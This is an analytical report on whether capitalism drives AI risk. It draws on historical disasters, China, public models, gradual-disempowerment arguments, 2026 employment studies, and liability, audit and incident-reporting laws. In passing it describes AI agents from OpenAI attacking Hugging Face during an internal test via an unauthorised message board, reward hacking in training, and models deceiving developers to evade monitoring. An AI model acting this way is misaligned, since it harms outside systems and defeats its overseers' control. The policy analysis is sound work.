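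Everyone involved with leaded petrol knew that lead was poisonous. Thomas Midgley, one of the fuel's inventors, had needed time off to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924 five workers died at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Newspapers covered the deaths, and several cities and states temporarily banned the fuel. At a public conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhausts would slowly poison the population. But a government committee found no good reason to prohibit the fuel. It recommended further research, most of which the industry then paid for. The federal government issued its first limits in 1973 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

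| | Sverdlovsk | Chernobyl | Leaded petrol in America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew of the danger? | military scientists and officials | the designers, by 1983 | the makers, and soon outside doctors |
| Who gained from carrying on? | the armed forces | officials with output targets | carmakers, oil companies and, in the short run, drivers |
| Who could object in public? | almost nobody | almost nobody | scientists, newspapers and local governments |
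| How long did correction take? | 13 years from the leak to the investigation on the spot | 3 years from the discovery, and only after the explosion | 49 years from the first deaths to national limits, 72 to the ban |

Leaded petrol is a difficult case for the hypothesis that free speech corrects mistakes faster. Critics could publish freely, but it still took them about half a century to get a national limit. Millions of people each lost a little health or intelligence and could not trace the loss to a car. The companies also paid for much of the research, so some expert was usually available to say that the danger was unproven. Leaded petrol surely hurt far more people than the leak at Sverdlovsk, which supports Lovely's claim that firms leave their costs to others.

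However, governments were not reliably quicker to give up leaded petrol. Algeria, where the state owned the refineries, was the last country to sell it for cars, in 2021.

The three cases also suggest which AI harms each kind of institution would handle badly. Sycophancy resembles leaded petrol, because it does a little damage to many people and companies profit from it. An AI's escape from a secret military project would be much more like the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. In Lovely's favour, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that could tell the public what had happened, and it did so within days. A ministry whose agents had attacked another ministry might have lied about the cause, as Soviet officials did when they blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat.

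### What the comparison can prove

The Soviet cases show that profit is not a necessary cause of reckless technology, but not that the economic system makes no difference. Grunewald picked them because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often each system has disasters. For that, we would also need to know how many dangerous laboratories and reactors each system ran without a disaster.

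We can't isolate the effect of profit by comparing leaded petrol with Sverdlovsk, because the cases differ in almost everything else, including censorship, the period and the type of hazard. Anthrax kills in days, while lead does its damage over years, and the Soviet Union of 1979 was a dictatorship as well as a planned economy.

Comparing the same technology under different owners is more informative. A state-owned company has run France's reactors for decades, and they have produced most of the country's electricity without a disaster like Chernobyl. France is also a democracy with courts and a free press, and its reactors have strong containment buildings, which Chernobyl's lacked. This suggests that bad design and weak outside scrutiny contributed more to the Soviet accident than public ownership did, although one country's good record is also thin evidence.

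Nuclear and biological weapons are a poor test of capitalism because governments ran the main programmes on both sides of the Cold War. The American programmes used private contractors but did not leave the big decisions to the market. The programmes are evidence of how states behave when they fear each other.

Rivalry is the biggest gap in Grunewald's argument. The Soviet Union competed with capitalist states throughout the Cold War, so its conduct doesn't show what a socialist world without such rivals would do. In the invented example near the start of this report, the risk was 8% when states raced and 3% when nobody did. Soviet history is evidence about the racing case. Chernobyl is slightly better evidence about a world without rivals, because a country with no enemies would still face pressure to keep a power station running, but the secrecy around nuclear technology came partly from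 its military origins.

Socialists can't take much comfort from this, though, because their remedy might then work only once every powerful state had adopted it.

### State and market in China

Grunewald inferred from China's national plans for AI and manufacturing that its motives were mostly security, control, strategic competition and growth. Lovely had heard that the Communist Party was less interested in AGI than in narrower uses such as facial recognition, which could help it stay in power, but he said he hadn't looked into this deeply.

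Both views have some merit. Many of China's best-known developers are companies that answer to owners or shareholders. Alibaba made its money from online shopping, Xiaomi sells phones and cars, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. The state steers them with plans, subsidies and rules. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses mostly on getting AI into factories, schools and public services, and aims for AI devices and agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027. DeepSeek, by contrast, says it wants to build AGI. On this evidence, the interest in AGI comes at least as much from private founders as from state planners, which gives Lovely some support. But a government that wants AI everywhere has good reasons to help the companies building the most capable kind.

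Schneier and Sanders attribute China's smaller, cheaper models to "a different political and economic system." Developers give these models away, and people can run them on personal computers. Schneier and Sanders think China is betting that such models will spread widely and perhaps bring it influence abroad. But their own account includes another explanation, that the United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips. A company that can't buy enough of the best chips has to economize under any system. Giving a product away is also an ordinary commercial tactic for a company that is behind, and Meta, a Silicon Valley company, did it with its Llama models.

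The end of the chip restrictions would help separate these explanations. If Chinese developers kept building small open models, state policy or commercial strategy would be the likelier cause, while a switch to huge closed models would suggest that they had built small open ones mostly because chips were scarce. For now, China is weak evidence about what happens to AI outside capitalism, because its developers work in markets, under state direction, and in a race with American companies.

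Schneier and Sanders also conclude from China's success that any pledge to scale back AI is futile. That argument is about rivalry between countries, so it would be equally strong or weak if every AI developer in the United States and China were state-owned.

### A public model in Switzerland

The Swiss public model Apertus, released in September 2025, is closer to what people on the left usually have in mind. Schneier and Sanders call it the best example of AI that serves neither private gain nor an authoritarian regime. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its makers published the training data and methods along with the model. Outside researchers can therefore check far more of it than of a commercial model, whose maker would reveal its work to competitors by publishing the same details.

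If a model like Apertus behaved strangely, people with no connection to the project could search the training data for the cause, which is a real advantage for safety. But the project has never had to deal with the dangers that worry people who fear loss of control. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models from the start, and nobody expects a model of that size to escape from its operators or take over anything. Its good record is therefore little evidence of how the project would handle a more dangerous model.

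Its makers were also not trying to beat the leading AI companies. A Swiss team that wanted to match those companies' models would need many times more computing power, and to get the money it would probably have to tell parliament that the country was falling behind. It would then feel some of the pressure that the companies feel. It would also have to train its model to carry out long tasks, probably with the same automatically marked tests. The experiments with the nonprofit Olmo models showed that reward hacking doesn't depend on who owns the model.

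A public laboratory could still decide to stay behind the frontier permanently and make models that are merely useful. This would be a safe choice for the laboratory and might be the best use of public money, but it would do nothing about the companies that keep advancing the frontier.

### If technology is not neutral

The argument so far has treated a technology as separate from its owner. Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, thinks socialists constantly make this mistake. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, he writes that they treat technology as "a neutral kit" that better institutions can put to use. On this view, capitalism misuses railways, nuclear plants and language models, and socialism would use them for the common good.

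His main target is Aaron Benanav, who has proposed an unusually detailed socialist economy. Benanav thinks capitalism and Soviet socialism both went wrong by maximising a single quantity, profit in one case and gross output in the other. He would have elected or representative bodies weigh several goals, such as ecology, free time and the quality of work, and use them to guide investment. This would be a sensible answer to the kind of proxy that kept Chernobyl running. In the town that had to divide its land between housing and parks, people could make parks one of the goals again.

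Morozov objects that such bodies would arrive too late. He cites the historian David Noble, who found that when factories could be automated in several ways, their owners chose the ones that moved knowledge from workers to managers, even when these were less efficient. Morozov thinks venture capital, advertising and cheaply scraped text have similarly shaped today's language models. The chat window, for example, was a product decision that encourages people to treat the model as someone to talk to. He also argues that people form their values partly by using these systems. By the time a board meets to decide what AI should do for education, AI will already have changed its members' ideas about writing and learning.

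Morozov's description does not fit all socialists equally well. The environmental website Resilience published a contribution to a dispute over the philosopher Kohei Saito, who has argued that socialists will have to "start from scratch in many cases". His opponents in Jacobin want to take over and build on what capitalism has produced, so the description fits them much better than it fits Saito.

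If Morozov is right, the continuation view has a stronger case for blaming capitalism, which would have influenced AI's design as well as its use. But putting the existing models under new owners would achieve less, because the owners would inherit the design. The Ignalina nuclear plant is a good precedent from the opposite transition, from a Soviet economy to a market one. Lithuania left the Soviet Union in 1990 and became a market economy, but it kept running Soviet-designed reactors until 2009. The new economic system did not change the reactors' physics, so engineers had to modify them.

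If a technology can have tendencies of its own, some of them may have nothing to do with capitalism, a possibility Morozov doesn't pursue. The chat window is clearly a commercial choice, but rewarding a system for measurable results is much less clearly one. To address that part of the danger, a socialist would need to change how people train AI, and Morozov says little about that in his essay.

He proposes a large number of experiments. A city might maintain open models trained on public documents for its schools and clinics, under rules set by residents, and artists and archivists might build others for endangered languages. People would try these arrangements, live with them, and change or abandon them. For models like these, that seems a good way to discover what AI could be like if it didn't have to make money. But the approach depends on being able to abandon an experiment that goes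 badly, as a city could with a disappointing school tutor, and that would be impossible after a loss of control over AI.

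## When obedient AI takes work and power from people

People could also lose control of their societies to AI systems that do exactly what they are told. Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits over AI, argued in *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026) that this deserves more attention than rogue machines because it requires neither a malfunction nor a villain. The title refers to the extinction of democracy, and he likens literal extinction to a lightning strike.

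Butterick compares AI to a mechanical tomato harvester that the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote about in 1980. It picked tomatoes very efficiently, but only the richer growers could afford one. Because the machine worked as intended, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. Butterick expects AI to have similar effects on people who write, program and advise for a living. He says AI companies mainly sell the replacement of labour because employers will pay more for a product that cuts their wage bill than for one that helps their staff.

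He accepts, for the sake of argument, the AI companies' promise that everyone will be materially better off. But he expects the companies to provide the "goodies" themselves, to avoid high taxes. People would then have a private contract instead of legal rights. An American who insults the government still gets unemployment benefits, because the constitution protects free speech, but a company could cut off anyone who insulted it.

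Butterick compares this arrangement to the company towns of the late 19th century, but dependence didn't always make their residents docile. In 1894 the workers of Pullman, Illinois, went on strike against the company that owned their homes. That company needed them to build its railway carriages, though, while the people in Butterick's future would depend on companies that had no use for their work.

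He thinks most owners of capital would lose too. A law firm that replaces its lawyers with AI saves money at first, but its competitors can buy the same AI, so the price of legal work falls. Eventually the AI company may sell legal work directly to the firm's clients.

Butterick sees all this as the acceleration of an old trend. He says American productivity has risen 74.4% since 1973 and wages only 9.2%. On those figures, wages would be about 60% higher if they had kept pace, although he says they would have more than doubled. Economists disagree about the size of the gap, which depends on how they measure pay and inflation.

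### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which companies are only one part of the problem. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people.

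States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders. A government funded by oil revenue instead of taxes has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Cultures have needed people to pass them on. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems wrote, selected and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human believers.

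The next step is that AI removes these needs. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that lets AI make the decisions more quickly, and a country that insists on human soldiers and officials may fear falling behind its rivals. Automation can also speed up simply because people expect it. If students stop training for work they think AI will take over, employers will later have fewer people to hire and more reason to use AI.

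Finally, the systems reinforce one another. Companies can use their profits to lobby governments and influence the voters who might otherwise restrain them. Repairing one system can also weaken another. If the state supports everyone out of AI profits, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, neither of which requires any AI to disobey people. In the milder one, people stay rich but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in extinction.

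The weakest step in the argument is the one from most people losing power to everyone losing it. Somebody would still own the AI-run businesses, and owners who can dismiss their AI managers have plenty of power. This would be an oligarchy, which is terrible for everyone else but leaves some people in control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would make decisions too quickly, and in too much detail, for owners to supervise, and that owners who insisted on supervising would lose to competitors who didn't. That could happen, but owners have an unusually strong interest in preventing it.

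In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) also objects that in such scenarios, feedback always makes matters worse and society slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organised against new technologies, regulated them and fought over them. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

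He is right that the scenario needs a better account of resistance. But resistance gets its force partly from people being needed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end that need. Opposition would therefore work much better early on, when the harm is still small and fewer people see a reason to object.

### A budget and a strike

Some invented numbers make the mechanism easier to see. Suppose a country has a national income of 100, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to business owners as profit. The state taxes only wages, at 30%, so it collects 18 and leaves workers with 42. Then AI reduces wages to 10% of national income. The last column assumes that AI also doubles the size of the economy.

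| | Before | After | After, with a doubled economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Revenue from the wage tax | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Tax on profits that restores revenue to 18 | 0% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Tax on profits that also restores workers' 42 | 0% | 55.6% | 22.2% |

If the state changes nothing, it loses five-sixths of its revenue. Raising the wage tax can't make up the loss, because even a rate of 100% would bring in only 10. A 16.7% tax on profits would. In the larger economy, a 22.2% tax on profits would also restore workers' old income, so the country can easily afford to look after everyone.

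This is politically difficult because 15 of the 18 units of revenue would now come from the owners. A finance minister would then worry much more about a few companies moving abroad than about millions of people with nothing to withhold. Butterick notes that income taxes provided 48% of American federal revenue in 2023 and payroll taxes another 36%, so a real government would face a similar change. It would be milder because the government already taxes some profits and part of its income tax falls on investors.

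A general strike loses even more of its force. Before AI, the machines stand idle without their operators, so a strike stops all production and costs the owners their whole profit of 40. With AI, suppose a strike stops only the work people still do, which is worth 10. Production falls from 100 to 90, but the owners no longer pay wages of 10, so their profit stays at 90 however long the strike lasts.

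This result depends on the AI being able to run everything else alone. If the last human workers included the only people who could repair the power grid, their strike would stop the whole economy and cost the owners 90. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny share of national income, yet they can ground every plane. The wage share is only a rough measure of workers' power because that power depends on whether anyone can replace them. A few workers could even become more powerful for a while as AI takes over the jobs around them.

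### The economic alignment problem

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI can't be aligned with human wellbeing if the economy that produces it aims at endless growth. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth and aim for everyone to have enough within environmental limits.

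They describe five facets of the problem. AI's capabilities are growing exponentially, which people tend to underestimate. Believers in acceleration trust markets to guide the technology. Explosive economic growth could wreck the environment, because people usually respond to gains in efficiency by producing and consuming more. Owners could use AI to replace workers and grow richer, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom they quote, says is "not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". Finally, people could lose the meaning and identity that work gives them.

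For this last facet, they offer new evidence from 417 occupations. In estimates from 2013, the jobs machines could most easily take over were the less satisfying ones. In estimates from 2023, which account for language models, this relationship weakens or even reverses. Teachers and therapists, for example, now appear more exposed. But the estimates measure which tasks AI might do, and many patients may still prefer a human therapist.

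The five facets are a useful list of what can go wrong when AI obeys its owners. O'Neill and colleagues are less convincing when they extend the argument to misaligned superintelligence. They write that developing AI in a growth economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. But developers train models to predict text, please users and pass tests, and building a model in a growth economy doesn't automatically give it the goal of growth.

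They also propose replacing maximising with *satisficing*, which means meeting several minimum requirements without pushing any of them to the extreme. In the earlier example of a town with ten units of land, a minimum of four units of parks would have stopped the housing AI at six units of housing. Welfare would have been 3.18, close to the best possible 3.22, but only if someone had remembered to include parks in the requirements.

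### Continuation or a break?

Butterick distinguishes between AI as a new technology, which creates new risks such as easier hacking, and AI as a "capitalist instrument", which amplifies old ones. He puts the loss of work in the second group. Yet to explain why workers might not win this time, he says that industry and workers still depended on each other in earlier conflicts. If AI ends that dependence, it does more than amplify the old conflict, because it also removes the source of workers' power.

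Capitalism has so far needed workers to make things and customers to buy them, and most customers have been workers. Both its critics and its defenders relied on this. Marx held that economic value comes from labour, and he expected workers to overthrow a system that couldn't do without them. A capitalism that needs hardly any workers would be new even by his account.

Companies' motives would still be familiar. A company that replaces 1,000 employees saves all their wages but loses only the small part of their spending that went on its own products. Most of the lost spending is an externality, because it falls on other companies. Every company can therefore have a good reason to automate, even if all of them would be better off with their old customers. If automation were complete, companies would sell mainly to their owners, to governments and to one another.

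The continuation view explains very well why people would start handing work and power to AI. It explains the resulting economy less well, because there has never been one in which most people were unnecessary. Strikes, consumer pressure and the need for taxpayers helped bring about past recoveries from capitalism's harms, so those recoveries are weak evidence that people would recover once they were no longer needed.

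### Would a planned economy escape?

A planned economy would have no trouble with the budget. If the state owned the machines in the example, it would receive the 90 units of profit directly, so losing the wage tax would matter little. But it would also depend even less on its citizens for money than the capitalist state would.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian rulers have needed people to staff their security forces, and have had to fear uprisings and coups. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, an order that obedient machines would have carried out. A government with AI police and an AI army could ignore a hostile population for much longer, whatever its economic system.

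Planners' one advantage would be that they could choose to keep people employed, because no competitor at home would force them to replace workers. But workers whose jobs a machine could already do have little more bargaining power than the unemployed, and foreign rivals might still push the planners to automate.

O'Neill and colleagues have in mind a more democratic system, with cooperatives and citizens' assemblies. This would be much safer than a dictatorship, because many people would share power from the start. But it would still depend on whoever controlled the AI systems accepting the assemblies' decisions. Shared ownership alone therefore doesn't remove the danger, though spreading control of the AI systems widely might.

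### New work, taxes and time

Many economists expect AI to create jobs as well as destroy them, as earlier technologies did. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks while people moved on to more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to know which sum to do. An AI that could do nearly all mental work could also do most of the new mental work it created. Their argument is sound for such an AI, but not for one that remains bad at even a modest number of important tasks.

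Another objection is that governments can tax the owners or spread ownership more widely. The budget example shows that this is affordable. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such redistribution makes people dependent on the state's goodwill, and Butterick adds the example of oil-rich countries. Venezuela was a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s, but Hugo Chávez used oil money to win popularity and concentrate power. Norway put its surplus oil revenue into a public investment fund, now worth over $2 trillion, and is still a robust democracy. Butterick complains of lax public spending and high dropout rates there, but these are small problems compared with dictatorship.

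Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Its oil fund is therefore good evidence that a democracy can share a windfall, but weaker evidence about a country that gets nearly everything from machines. It would be best to set up such a fund while people still have the power to insist on it.

Adoption may also be slow. According to O'Neill and colleagues, low forecasts of AI's effect, such as a few per cent of extra GDP over a decade, assume that companies take time to adopt it and that demand for its products runs out. But those forecasts are based only on the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4. Slow adoption would give people time to retrain and write new tax laws, but it would not change the eventual outcome if AI kept improving.

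### The employment figures of 2026

If AI is beginning to make people unnecessary, young office workers may be among the first affected. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in less exposed occupations rose by about 10%. The first group is therefore about 19% smaller than if it had grown at the same rate as the second (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

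A year earlier the gap was 15%. It comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

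Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these descriptive facts don't establish that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern.

A rival explanation is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it makes junior staff harder to supervise and slower to learn, so employers prefer experienced people. They studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The two causes are hard to separate because office jobs are exposed to both. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and janitors near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77.

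When Lambert and Schindler considered remote work and AI separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also supports their case. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Employ America cites a government survey in which only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI as late as September 2023.

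Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap persists when they control for remote work, and that it kept widening into 2026. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because theirs concerns the number of young employees up to June 2026, while the other concerns the junior share of hiring up to 2025. Remote work could have started the decline and AI continued it. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work prepared the way for AI by putting routine office tasks into a form that machines could read.

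Other studies have mixed results. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports on a study of more than 21,000 American firms. Those that spent most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% over the following two years, perhaps because fast-growing firms buy more of everything, including AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that the unemployment rate of graduates in occupations more exposed to AI rose by 0.55 percentage points, but that the fall in employment was among young workers without a degree.

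Graduate unemployment has not spiked overall. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) puts the rate for recent American graduates at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, well below its pandemic peak. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be behind the weak job market, because unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees. That is a reasonable argument against AI as the main cause of the general weakness, but AI could still be having a smaller effect in particular occupations.

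Even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, the result would be very far from disempowerment. Suppose the young workers in exposed jobs would otherwise earn 2% of all wages, and no other workers get the money they lose. Wages would then fall from 60% of national income to about 59.8%, compared with 10% in the budget example. The studies also measure jobs, not whether governments have become less responsive or owners have stopped understanding their own companies.

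Present figures can't rule out gradual disempowerment either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. This can happen because the tasks that still need people limit overall output, so people who can do them are in demand until AI learns those tasks too. Early job losses don't refute the optimists, either. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, and separates employment at existing American firms from employment at firms that entered later. If much of the new work comes from companies that don't exist yet, today's payrolls won't include it.

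Measuring dependence directly would give better evidence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to AI systems, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. A steady rise in all three, along with a falling wage share, would be much more worrying than a bad year for graduates.

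## Rules that serve both concerns

A critic of capitalism and someone who fears losing control of AI can support the same law without agreeing on where the danger comes from. For example, both can support liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused. The critic wants companies to bear their own costs instead of passing them on to other people. The person worried about control may think AI would be dangerous under any owner, but still expects developers to take more care if they have to pay for their mistakes.

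### Damages a company can't pay

Suppose a safety measure costs $20 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. On average it saves society 0.005 × $10 trillion = $50 billion, so it is well worth the price. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, whatever a court awards, so the measure saves it only 0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion, and it won't spend the $20 billion. The threat of a lawsuit would justify the spending only for a company worth more than $4 trillion, twice Anthropic's reported valuation before its share sale.

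Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worst for the disasters that holders of the distinct-risk view fear most, since nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Liability works much better for harm that a company can afford to pay for, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking.

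Compulsory insurance can put more money at stake than a company owns. Suppose a start-up worth $10 billion could cause $100 billion of harm, and a $200 million precaution would cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%. Without insurance, the start-up can lose only its $10 billion, so the precaution saves it an expected $50 million and it doesn't take it. If the law makes the start-up insure the whole $100 billion, the precaution lowers a fair premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so the start-up pays for the precaution. The insurer also has a reason to check that the precaution is real.

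Insurance can't do the same for a $10 trillion disaster. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, have less than $1 trillion of capital combined. If the trillion-dollar company had to buy $500 billion of cover, the safety measure would save it $7.5 billion instead of $5 billion, still far less than the measure costs. An insurer would also have no past claims to base the premium on.

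Fines imposed before any harm occurs avoid the problem of bankruptcy, because the government can collect them while the company still has money. In the original example, skipping the measure leaves the company $15 billion better off. If inspectors catch half of the companies that skip it, the fine has to exceed $30 billion to change the decision. Real fines are much smaller. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation of its new AI safety law and $3 million for each later one. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. The European Union can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the limit would be $1.5 billion.

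A direct safety rule requires a specific safety measure, and a regulator can enforce it by stopping the work. The rule doesn't require anyone to calculate whether the risk is 1% or 0.5%, which nobody can do. But the regulator has to know what to require. That is fairly easy for failures like those behind the Hugging Face attack, since a rule could require developers to isolate such tests properly and monitor them. A rule for keeping a superintelligence under control is much harder to write, because no engineer yet knows what it should require.

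### Letting outsiders see in

An insurer or inspector can't do much without knowing what happens inside the company. Akerman, a law firm, points out that California and New York make frontier developers publish safety plans but have no clear way to check whether the developers follow them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, which large developers must commission every year from 2028.

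Critics of capitalism have long wanted outside audits of powerful companies. People worried about misalignment also want them because a developer may be mistaken about its own AI model. Pinter's model also supports moving some spending from AI capacity to verification.

However, the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own plan. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the audit report to describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The version that the state Senate passed doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the model is safe, so a developer that perfectly followed a weak plan could still get an excellent report.

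The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad ones. Illinois forbids auditors to hold a financial interest in the developer or to charge a fee that depends on the audit's result. But a developer that dislikes the result can hire a different auditor the next year.

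In September 2026, California passed AB 1405, a law on auditors' independence. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the signed law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions a ban only while the auditor is taking part in the audit. On that reading, an auditor could seek a job with the company as soon as their work on the audit ended.

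Nonprofit evaluators can depend on developers too. OpenAI gave METR the computing credits, worth about $400,000, that it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR also did the work with a model from the same family as the attackers. METR might have found it hard to investigate without OpenAI's goodwill, though the gift isn't evidence that it went easy on the company. A levy on developers could pay for such work instead. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its law, and it could fund evaluators the same way.

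Developers could also let evaluators work inside the company all year. An annual auditor mostly sees documents, but an *embedded evaluator* can see models long before release and hear staff argue about a risk before anyone writes the official account. Anthropic already gives METR's staff insider access, but it can withdraw that access. None of the state laws discussed here requires embedded evaluators. A law that did would need to protect them from removal, and would probably need to rotate them, since people who work together for years tend to start thinking alike.

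### What counts as an incident

A duty to report incidents appeals to both camps because small accidents are the best available warning of large ones, and companies have a reason to keep quiet about them. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once they have good reason to believe one has occurred, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, California allows 15 days unless the risk is imminent.

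The definition matters much more than the deadline. Illinois recognises four kinds of critical incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm, which means a single incident with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
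- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The attack on Hugging Face probably doesn't fit the first three. Nobody died, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The last arguably applies, because the agents used an unauthorised message board, but OpenAI wasn't monitoring what they wrote, so they may not have needed to deceive anyone. Even under this law, then, OpenAI might have had no duty to report one of the most alarming AI accidents so far. The deadline wouldn't have helped at first either, because OpenAI didn't yet know the agents were its own.

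Most people would also never see the reports. Illinois exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, and the public gets an anonymised summary once a year from 2029. That may be enough for people who mainly want the government to notice a dangerous model, but it won't satisfy those who want voters to be able to hold particular companies to account.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a narrow definition leaves out, if the law protects them. Illinois protects employees whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, outside evaluators or the general public, so it would not have applied to Jacob Coxon's posts on X. Employees in other jobs have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

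### The laws in late 2026

Some critics argue that rules tied to a model's public release would have missed accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 has this weakness. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks developers to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release. That review would start too late to prevent accidents during training.

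The EU's AI Act is the most powerful of these laws, but it has a similar gap. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and restrict them or withdraw them from the market. Makers of the largest models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply only to models placed on the European market. The act's preamble exempts a company's own model if its use is purely internal, isn't needed to provide a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether an agent that breaks into another company still qualifies for this exemption, but a model that stays inside the laboratory mostly falls outside the act.

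The American states go further on internal use. In Illinois, a large developer's plan must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight, and the developer must send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says New York requires the same safety plans as SB 53, California's 2025 frontier law, which cover internal use. Reports of critical incidents in New York must also state whether the incident involved internal use, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance.

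California's newer laws add less than their titles suggest. SB 813 has the state designate organisations competent to assess AI, but according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it doesn't require any developer to hire one. It therefore applies to an internal model only when the developer volunteers.

The wording of the White House accord of 29 September 2026 describes the summer's accidents better than the Illinois definition does, but the accord is voluntary. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* covers training as well as deployment, and the companies promise that their models will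 not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". President Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

| Measure | Can a government enforce it? | Does it reach models used only inside the company? | Outside checks |
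|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | yes | mostly not | the Commission can evaluate models |
| Illinois SB 315 | yes, with the main duties from 2028 | yes | yearly audit |
| New York RAISE Act | yes, from January 2027 | yes | no required audit |
| California SB 813 | not against developers | only if the developer volunteers | optional |
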